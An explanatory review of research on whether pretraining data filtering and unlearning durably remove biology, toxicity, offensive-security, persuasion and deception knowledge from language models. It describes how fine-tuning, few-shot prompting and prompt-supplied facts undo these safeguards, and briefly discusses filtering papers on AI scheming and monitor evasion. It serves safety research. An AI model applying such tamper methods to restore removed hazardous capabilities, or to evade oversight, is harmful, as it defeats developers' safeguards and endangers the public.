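# Cyber-offense, persuasion and deception in language models: what relearning shows about removing them

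## What separates harmful style from harmful capability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. Along with grammar and general knowledge, a model usually learns things its developer doesn't want it to, such as slurs, specialist biology that could help someone build a weapon, and ways of breaking into computers. Developers can try to remove these things. Whether the removal lasts matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because anyone with the files can train the model further and nobody can recall the copies.

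Experiments published since 2025 suggest that some removals last much longer than others. Toxic language returns after little retraining, while specialist biology knowledge that a developer kept out of the training text takes a lot of retraining to add. Offensive security (finding and exploiting software flaws), persuasion and deception don't fit cleanly into either category.

### Training, filtering and unlearning

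Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and its parameters are adjusted to make it slightly better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Everything after that is post-training, which produces most of a chatbot's refusals. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it prefers.

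In data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents or tokens from the corpus before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge or behaviour. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, describes further controls that operate while the model runs, such as a program that blocks certain outputs. These controls do little for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can leave them off.

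Retraining often reverses unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, assume that others can rapidly undo it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this took a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters on a small batch of text. According to the same summary, undoing pretraining data filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute. The usual explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats in its review of the field, is that unlearning may suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it.

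Relearning cost is the data or compute needed to bring a filtered or unlearned model back to the level of a stated reference model. Harmful content is style-like if a model reproduces it after little retraining because it needs almost no new information. It is capability-like if its relearning cost stays high because the model must acquire facts or skills it lacks. Both labels are based on relearning cost, so the same subject can move from one to the other depending on what else the model has learned. This distinction is separate from the one between ability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is how often it does so unasked or under pressure.

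### Biology as the capability end

The main evidence for capability-like content comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science.

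The team had a language model list terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, then flagged every document that contained two or more of them. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter removed the same pretraining documents but used a small classifier to recheck the flagged annealing documents, and about half of those were kept. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the unfiltered model.

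O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are closely related to dangerous ones but fairly harmless themselves. The benchmark is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options scores 25%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.20%, the strongly filtered one 34.68% and the weakly filtered one 33.87%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered ones fell to about chance. The team saw no apparent net loss in knowledge outside biology.

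The team then tried to restore the biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the papers behind the benchmark, using 305 million tokens over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model that nobody had attacked. However, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiment, reports that every model's score rose under retraining, and it claims "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights. For comparison with unlearning, the team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples. Retraining on the biology papers soon restored the lost scores, and so did retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text with no dangerous biology in it. Retraining on the encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models'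 scores.

Withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining is very little protection in computing terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and hope that the difficulty of getting suitable data will deter attackers. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and someone who wanted really dangerous material would have to find or write it with expert help. So the protection is strongest where good retraining text is scarce, though they say nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to the damage it can do. The protection also fails when someone pastes the missing biology into the prompt, because the filtered models could use it.

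*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, though its test ran for only 293 updates.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a smaller result in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document in a pretraining corpus for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the removed text. Accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The raw drop is 2.9 points, so the figure needs explaining. A model that knows nothing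 still gets 25% by guessing, and only the part above 25% counts as knowledge:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

Filtering removed one third of the above-chance score. Each accuracy has an error of ±0.4 points, which is large relative to such small margins. With both errors at their extremes, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 47% for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the models and question sets differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. They did not test retraining, so their result supports the claim that filtering lowers knowledge but does not show how long the effect lasts.

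They also tried adding a second check, using the classifier that best distinguished harmful from harmless documents in a synthetic test set, but the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones and that "harm" is hard to specify in a prompt. The filter failed even though the field has an unusually technical vocabulary.

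### Toxicity and compliance as the style end

Filtering toxic text out of training data changes how a model talks by default. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that models trained on filtered web text produced less toxic output, and that stronger filters tended to lower it further. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found the same, but also that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity. Two papers from 2025 argued against filtering because of this side effect.

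Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. The researchers then applied several methods for making the models less toxic, including steering and preference training. Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Preference training teaches the model using pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below measure toxicity on one of their two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

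| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic under every treatment, though with ordinary fine-tuning the difference was slight. Li and colleagues think that when toxicity is rare in the training text, the model's representation of it overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages those too. With more examples, they argue, the representation becomes more distinct and a developer can suppress it more precisely. The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training text was from 4chan, then shrank. It is a good experiment on a small model, but it doesn't measure how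 easily a model relearns toxicity after developers suppress it, because Li and colleagues did not retrain the detoxified models on toxic text. They also call the work a case study of toxicity.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a wider class of harmful text and measured a different outcome, whether models comply with harmful requests. They scored web documents for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. After all the models were fine-tuned to refuse, nearly all of them refused nearly everything. They differed only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals despite having nothing to do with safety. The model pretrained on unselected text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the one pretrained only on the safest documents.

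So the filter made things slightly worse, but adding text helped. When Maini and colleagues rewrote the moderately harmful documents to explain why the content was harmful, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays of moral instruction lowered it to 20.0%. They think a model that never sees harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

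Mathematics exercises are a mild test. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran a harsher one on two of Maini's models, one filtered and one unfiltered. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then counted how often each gave usable answers to new requests. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the user puts several examples of compliance before the request, without any retraining.

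### The conjecture in *Deep Ignorance*

Filtering biology text gave protection that lasted through thousands of steps, while filtering generally harmful text gave almost none. O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings by suggesting a limit to Maini and Li's argument that a model must know bad behaviour to avoid it. They suggest that the argument holds for propensities such as toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests, or adherence to a set of principles, none of which require precise knowledge. They suspect that it does not hold for scientific or engineering facts, which are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. For such facts, filtering can build a durable safeguard.

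The reasoning is plausible. Someone who wants a rude model has to supply hardly any information, because a model that can write English can already produce rude text and only has to be made to do so. That little information won't get a model to state the result of a virology experiment that was absent from its training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given level on a task. A few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in translation, instruction following and mathematical reasoning. Similarly, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that mildly contaminated post-training data was enough to induce each behavioural trait it tried, and that filtering out individual tokens worked less reliably against the broad, diffuse traits.

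But this is a conjecture, and O'Brien and colleagues write "we speculate." Their appendix is evidence for it, as they say, though they warn that the models were small. The comparison also changes several things at once. The biology models had four times as many parameters as Maini's and no training in refusal. The attack on them used far more text, and the team scored them on factual questions but scored Maini's on compliance. The filters had different targets, and a list of virology terms picks out its documents much more sharply than a general rating of harmfulness can. Any of these might account for part of the difference in results. A cleaner test would apply both kinds of filter to the same model and attack both versions in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues also did not test offensive security, persuasion or deception, so any claim about whether their result extends to those fields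 is an inference from biology and toxicity.

The conjecture also leaves out general skill, which is neither a precise fact nor a propensity. Rathi and Radford (2026) run into this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they remove single tokens instead of whole documents. They write that an ideal filter would cut exactly the text that makes a model more dangerous, whereas theirs cuts text whose subject is related to the danger. For virology, the two may be nearly the same text. They differ when a harmful task depends on something a model can learn from harmless text. Mathematical reasoning is a skill, yet the kilobyte result shows that it is easy to bring out of a model that already acquired it in pretraining. Such a skill would behave like style under retraining, however technical it looks.

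### Why security, persuasion and deception are mixtures

Offensive security has the clearest factual component of the three. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program, often in particular versions of it, and an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw) depends on exact details. According to the conjecture, a filter can remove this kind of knowledge. Much of the rest is programming. Developers read unfamiliar code and work out why it fails when they fix bugs, and a model can learn these skills from text that mentions no attacks. Propensity also affects whether the model agrees to attack a system and whether it keeps to the targets it was given. A filter for security documents would mainly remove facts. Someone could remove the refusals with examples of compliance and no security knowledge.

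Persuasion, which means changing what people believe or do, is much harder to filter out of training data. It draws on ordinary facts about the topic and the audience. The skill lies in choosing the argument that will move a given reader and putting it well, and a model can learn that from advertisements, sermons, newspaper columns, court judgments and letters of complaint. No list of terms would separate such text from the rest of the corpus. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues more generally that filtering by keyword or domain removes specific facts more easily, while removing abstract concepts or viewpoints takes more sophisticated, model-based methods. The propensity that matters most here is for manipulation, which means persuading people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Two models could write equally well but differ greatly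 in how readily they invent a statistic to win an argument.

Deception, causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some outcome, needs the least special information. To mislead a person about a fact, a model needs the fact and some idea of what the person already believes. Keeping a deception going is harder because the false story has to stay consistent and hold up against whatever the other person is likely to check, which takes general skill at reasoning about other people's beliefs. The remaining component is propensity, which is whether the model deceives when nobody has asked it to or when an honest answer would put it at a disadvantage. The existing filtering experiments do not measure information, skill and propensity separately. Maini and colleagues included requests involving hacking, deception and disinformation in their refusal dialogues, but they report one compliance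 rate for all categories.

As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could filter out research papers describing how an AI system might scheme, deceive or sabotage, together with documents that encourage it. They ran no experiment on this, but hope it would make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. If the conjecture in *Deep Ignorance* is right, filtering should reduce the capability more than the inclination. Papers on how to evade a particular monitoring scheme are few and precise, so removing them might well take away that ability. The inclination would be harder to filter out, and adding text may improve it more than removing text. In Maini's experiment, adding moral essays had a greater effect on compliance than removing text did, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inserting synthetic documents into the pretraining mix improved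 models' tendencies without an obvious need for filtering.

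## How is relearning cost measured, and what can it miss?

Relearning cost is the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens, taken from text on the removed subject, that the altered model needs to do as well as a reference model. The reference is usually a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

"As well" can mean an equal test score or an equal loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. If $L_M(n)$ is the loss of a model altered by method $M$ after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of the reference model, then the cost is

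$$C(M)=\min\{\,n : L_M(n)\le L_{\text{ref}}\,\}$$

For a test score the inequality turns round. Costs at different model sizes are hard to compare directly, so Glarou and Jaggi also divide each one by the cost for a model of the same size whose developer only filtered documents:

$$R(M)=\frac{C(M)}{C(\text{filtering})}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the attacker needs twice as much text as filtering alone would demand, which may still be very little.

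Relearning cost also depends on how well the attacker fine-tunes. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) slows retraining and makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried a range of learning rates for every model and kept whichever reached the target first. Someone else may still find a faster method, so a published relearning cost is an upper bound on how much text an attacker needs.

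### Compute slowdown during pretraining

A different measure produces much larger numbers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and filtered out medicine. Medicine was a stand-in, because models this small are too weak to show whether a filter has removed a truly dangerous capability. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the ratio of the two:

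$$S=\frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30× for document filtering and more than 7,000× for token filtering, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder. An unfiltered model would predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Both kinds of filtering were more effective for larger models.

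The 7,000× figure is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford estimated the unfiltered model's compute from a line through their results at different model sizes. Under their training recipe, compute grows with about the square of model size, so the smallest model used roughly 1/900 as much as the largest. The figure therefore seems to depend on the line continuing below the smallest model they trained. The general finding doesn't depend on that line alone, since the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

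The slowdown also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Medicine has a vocabulary that a classifier can learn to recognise, so a subject without one would presumably give a smaller slowdown.

More importantly, the slowdown measures how poorly the filtered corpus teaches medicine, but an attacker would train on medical papers instead. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on text from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research. For comparison, they included a model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a trained model's internal activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction while leaving its activations on other text roughly unchanged. To match the unfiltered model, the document-filtered model needed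 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. Token filtering therefore took roughly nine times as many tokens to reverse as document filtering, whereas their slowdowns differed more than 200-fold.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi used the same stand-in subject and much the same training recipe, but asked whether a developer could make relearning harder by training against the removed documents as well as leaving them out. Their largest models had 1.03 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The document filter was deliberately broad and removed a fifth of the corpus. On a test sample, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

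Their own method, DETER, starts from this filtered corpus. After every 50 ordinary steps, training includes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This step reverses the sign of the training objective, which makes the text less predictable to the model. The extra steps add about 2% to training compute, and the ordinary steps repair most of the damage they do to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

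The team compared this with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining. They fine-tuned every model on PubMed until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Treatment | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M | Ratio to filtering at 1,030M |
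|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 2.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the number of tokens needed for relearning by 20, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. The multiple grew with every increase in size, while the advantage from RMU hardly changed. That is a strong result for an addition to training that takes so little compute. But both token budgets are small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge, at about 0.0005% and 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining. Each fine-tuning step uses 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up after two or three steps and the suppressed one after about fifty. The ratio of 20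 is therefore rather coarse, since one step more or less for the filtered model would change it a lot.

The trend also calls for caution because the team pretrained each model only once and, at the largest size, used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering than at the smaller ones. They say the results do not establish what would happen in bigger models or with hazardous subjects.

RMU is harder to undo than document filtering in this table but easier in Rathi and Radford's experiment. This is probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained without the medical documents, whereas Rathi and Radford seem to have applied it to one trained on them. Comparisons with document filtering also depend on how strict the filter is. Token filtering was about nine times as durable as document filtering in the earlier work and about twice as durable here, where the document filter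 was set to let almost nothing through.

The same experiments show that a model's score before the attack is a poor predictor of how much retraining it will take to restore the knowledge. At 1,030 million parameters, the RMU model looked worse at medicine than the suppressed one. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 4.69 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.09 for the suppressed model, yet it needed only about a fourteenth as much retraining. Glarou and Jaggi also trained two versions of a 113-million-parameter suppressed model that differed only in whether the ordinary steps and the reversed steps shared the training algorithm's running statistics. Sharing them raised the loss on PubMed by 10.99 and keeping them separate raised it by 0.47, but the relearning ratios were almost the same, at 1.62 and 1.66. Nearly all of the first model's extra loss disappeared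 within a few steps of fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at the score after unlearning would have picked the wrong model.

### Why 0.1 million and 300 million tokens can both be right

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens of retraining on biology papers. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth as many. Both experiments filtered out documents on a technical subject and then fine-tuned on scientific papers, so the difference in tokens needs explaining.

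Scale explains part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained models nearly seven times larger on 550 billion tokens. But even as a share of pretraining, their attack took about 0.055%, over a hundred times the share that sufficed for Glarou and Jaggi. The filters also differed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrow set of dangerous topics, while Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues also report a single learning rate of 0.00002 for their main attack, while the fastest rate against Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model was 0.001. The best rate depends on the model and the training algorithm, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but O'Brien and colleagues' slower attack could account for part of the difference.

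The choice of measure probably explains more of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on biomedical papers. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, while the suppressed model's was 8.04 above, so the filtered model had very little to recover by that measure.

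The unfiltered model had also trained on web pages, with no special exposure to PubMed. Research papers have standard headings, stock phrases, and fixed ways of citing other work and reporting statistics. A model can learn these conventions from a few hundred pages and predict the next paper better without having learned any medicine. So the filtered model may know less medicine than the unfiltered one and have matched the reference only because it knows the conventions better. Knowing them would not help it answer a question about what a particular mutation does.

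That explanation is an inference, because neither team measured how much of the fall in loss came from format and how much from facts. One of Glarou and Jaggi's checks fits it. They stopped fine-tuning each model when it first matched the reference on PubMed, then tested it on medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the reference before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterward, so it had not caught up at all on the questions. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fine-tuned model gave each token of a right answer about a fifth of the probability that the reference gave it. The suppressed model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, but it was also still well behind.

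One weakness of the check is that loss on questions unrelated to medicine also rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.15 above the reference for the filtered model, so training on research papers may have made the models a little worse at answering questions of any kind. The team also ran the check only on models of up to 521 million parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite worry, that their filtered models scored badly because they had trained on too few multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 36 million tokens of such questions, after using their list of terms to remove any about dangerous biology. Both models gained about two points on the biology benchmark, so the gap of nearly ten points between them remained. They conclude that the filtered model's low score most likely reflects missing knowledge.

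The choice of measure matters even more for a practical skill. Fine-tuning a model on security reports or campaign speeches could return its loss on similar documents to normal, but its ability to find a flaw in a program or change a reader's mind has to be tested separately. That ability might recover much later, or it might never have been lost if it didn't depend on those documents.

### Hidden knowledge and new knowledge

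Researchers also can't tell from a token count whether retraining taught the model something it lacked or uncovered something that unlearning had only hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning time has no reliable baseline for telling these apart. Knowing that an unlearned model recovered after 500 steps, for example, isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge was still there.

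They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, then the finished weights should look no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same unlearning. Formally, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

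$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The test uses a set of independent facts, so knowing all but one doesn't help anyone guess the last. The developer applies unlearning to the whole set. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on a random part of the set, called T, and the model is tested only on the rest, called V. Since T contains no clue to V, a model that answers V correctly after training on T must have had those answers in its weights all along, and the fine-tuning only undid whatever was hiding them.

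Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an open-weight model from Meta. One dataset paired major events of the twentieth century with their dates, and others came from a general knowledge exam and from WMDP. In each, T held 628 facts and V held 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the attack would not depend on the original wording. The result is a recovery rate:

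$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}$$

The unlearning methods tested were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. When unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% under every method, so the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

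The denominator is well chosen because the original model also trains on T, so any benefit from practising the question format raises both the numerator and the denominator and largely cancels. The comparison on PubMed papers lacks this control because the reference model there got no fine-tuning. A smaller flaw is that the ratio gives credit for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. The 88% recovery rate is far above that, but the share of actual knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88%.

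Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on made-up birthdays, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught this way than on facts learned in pretraining. Experiments that teach a model a secret and then try to remove it may therefore overstate how well the method works.

The experiment dates from 2024 and covers only a few unlearning methods, but later results with RMU agree with it. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. A filtered model is a fair substitute for the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing, because it shows how many tokens relearning takes when the model never saw most of the material. An unlearned model that recovers on fewer tokens than a filtered one had probably kept some of the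 knowledge.

The method cannot test a skill, because it needs facts that don't help with one another. Deeb and Roger had to build a reduced version of WMDP partly because the original contains questions that test skills. Someone who practises debugging on 600 programs gets better at debugging the next 150. If a model did the same after training on T, the improvement could be revival or ordinary learning, and we could not tell which from the score on V. For much of offensive security, and for nearly all of persuasion and deception, there is no clean way to split the material into a T and a V that don't help with each other.

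### Supplying the facts in the prompt

All of these measurements assume that the missing knowledge has to get back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could instead use knowledge supplied with the question. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers behind their benchmark and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The tested model received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

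When given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered one did. The relearning cost by this route is zero fine-tuning tokens. Models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles internal processing of harmful text, resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different things, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

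The exam was easy by design. Picking an answer out of a short abstract takes only reading comprehension, so it doesn't show that a filtered model could combine twenty papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could read it himself, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a chatbot that repeats a passage, but it is weaker for an agent, a model that carries out a long task with tools, because the person may want the work done without having to understand the passage. Rathi and Radford raise a related doubt about their own results. Sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples that a search tool supplies, in which case filtering would stop improving as models grow and start to work less well.

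### Four questions to put to each skill

In each of security, persuasion and deception, a token count is informative for some parts and misleading for others. Four questions help distinguish them.

1. Are its facts rare? Rarity helps both the filter and the defence against retraining, but it is not enough if the material is scattered. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, acquired some basic French from the odd phrase that those pages quoted.

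2. Can a model derive it from benign skills? If so, tests of recall won't reveal how much ability is left after filtering. The researcher has to set problems whose answers appear in no document.

3. Can someone look it up? Where a public page contains the missing detail and the model can read it, relearning cost overstates the protection. The measurement should then include a condition in which the model has the page, and preferably a task longer than answering one question about it.

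4. Is the experiment measuring ability or propensity? Deeb and Roger note that tests of what an unlearned model answers when asked capture its propensity to use the knowledge and can miss knowledge that is still there. The reverse error is possible as well. If a hundred examples make a model deceive its users as often as some reference model does, they may have changed only how often it deceives, and the low relearning cost would be no evidence about how well it could do so before.

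## How much offensive security knowledge is in ordinary training text?

Offensive security has four parts: facts about systems and their known flaws, skill with tools, reasoning from a flaw to a working exploit, and long operations, in which an attacker works through a network in many steps. Legitimate material teaches all four, because programmers, administrators and defenders need most of the same knowledge.

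Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, collected a lot of this material to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant for security staff. Their source lists show roughly how much text exists for each part.

| Part | Ordinary material that teaches it | Examples from the RedSage collection |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about systems and flaws | Vulnerability databases, catalogues of weaknesses, protocol standards | 194,134 vulnerability records (60.2M tokens) |
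| Fluency with tools | Manuals, command cheat sheets, tool documentation | 13,966 documents (85.2M tokens) |
| From flaw to exploit | Courses, competition write-ups, source code and its patches | 4,032 tutorials, articles and write-ups (37.8M tokens) |
| Long operations | Incident reports, the longest write-ups, practice | No separate count |

The vulnerability records average only 310 tokens each and come from a US government database that administrators use to decide what to patch. They are the part of offensive security that most resembles virology, although anyone can look them up, unlike much dangerous biology.

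Tool documentation is harder to assign to attackers or defenders. Most of the tool text in the table is general command-line manuals and cheat sheets, and only about 6 million tokens cover Kali Linux, a version of Linux that bundles security tools. A filter that removed the general material would make a model worse at running any computer.

Write-ups of capture-the-flag competitions show most openly how to reason from a flaw to an exploit. In these competitions, players break into systems that the organisers deliberately made vulnerable. The 596 write-ups in the collection average more than 18,000 tokens, long enough to explain each step. A model can also learn some of this reasoning from patches, even when they don't mention attacks, because comparing a program before and after a repair shows what was wrong with it.

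Long operations probably depend least on security text. An attacker has to keep track of what has worked, recover from dead ends and decide what to try next. An agent can practise all of that on ordinary programming jobs. Written accounts of attacks help less, since they tend to leave out the failed attempts.

### Security text on the open web

To find more training text, Suryanto and colleagues built a classifier for security text, using forum categories, tags and keywords as labels. They ran it over FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages gathered between 2013 and 2024. The classifier flagged about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens. The paper gives two totals for FineWeb, so the security share is 0.6% if FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens and 0.52% if it has 17.2 trillion. The paper also gives a share of 0.77%, which fits neither total.

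Whichever figure is right, it covers all security text, much of it defensive. A forum category indicates a post's subject but not whether the post would help an attacker, so advice on choosing a password counts the same as a working exploit. The count therefore doesn't measure how much of the 89.8 billion tokens is dangerous. Much of the text is also duplicated. After the team mixed in some general educational text and removed near-duplicates, 46.8 billion tokens remained, so the distinct security text is at most about half of the first count.

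Security text is a small enough share of the corpus that its size alone wouldn't prevent filtering. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a much larger share of its corpus without apparent harm to other knowledge. The amount of security text matters less than how much a model can learn about security from the other 99% of the corpus.

### What further training on security text added

Two groups have measured the effect of training an existing model on more security text. Suryanto and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model already trained on 36 trillion tokens. They trained it on 11.7 billion tokens of the filtered web text, including the general text mixed into it, then on their curated collection. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) selected far less source material, 64.7 million tokens of vulnerability records, taxonomies, reports and guidance.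 They had a language model rewrite it as textbook chapters, paraphrases, explanations, and questions with answers, which produced 936 million tokens for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and training as an assistant.

| Model | Security training added | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage 8B, base | 11.7B tokens of web text, then under 1B curated | 80.8% | 84.6% |
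| RedSage 8B, assistant | The same, plus 0.35B of conversations | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| MiST 8B, assistant | 0.94B rewritten, plus 0.35B of conversations | 48.6% | 61.7% |
| MiST 32B, assistant | The same | 54.6% | 63.2% |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the RedSage scores are averages over nine tests and the MiST scores are averages over thirteen, many of them different and harder. An assistant version of RedSage scored 56.5% on MiST's tests.

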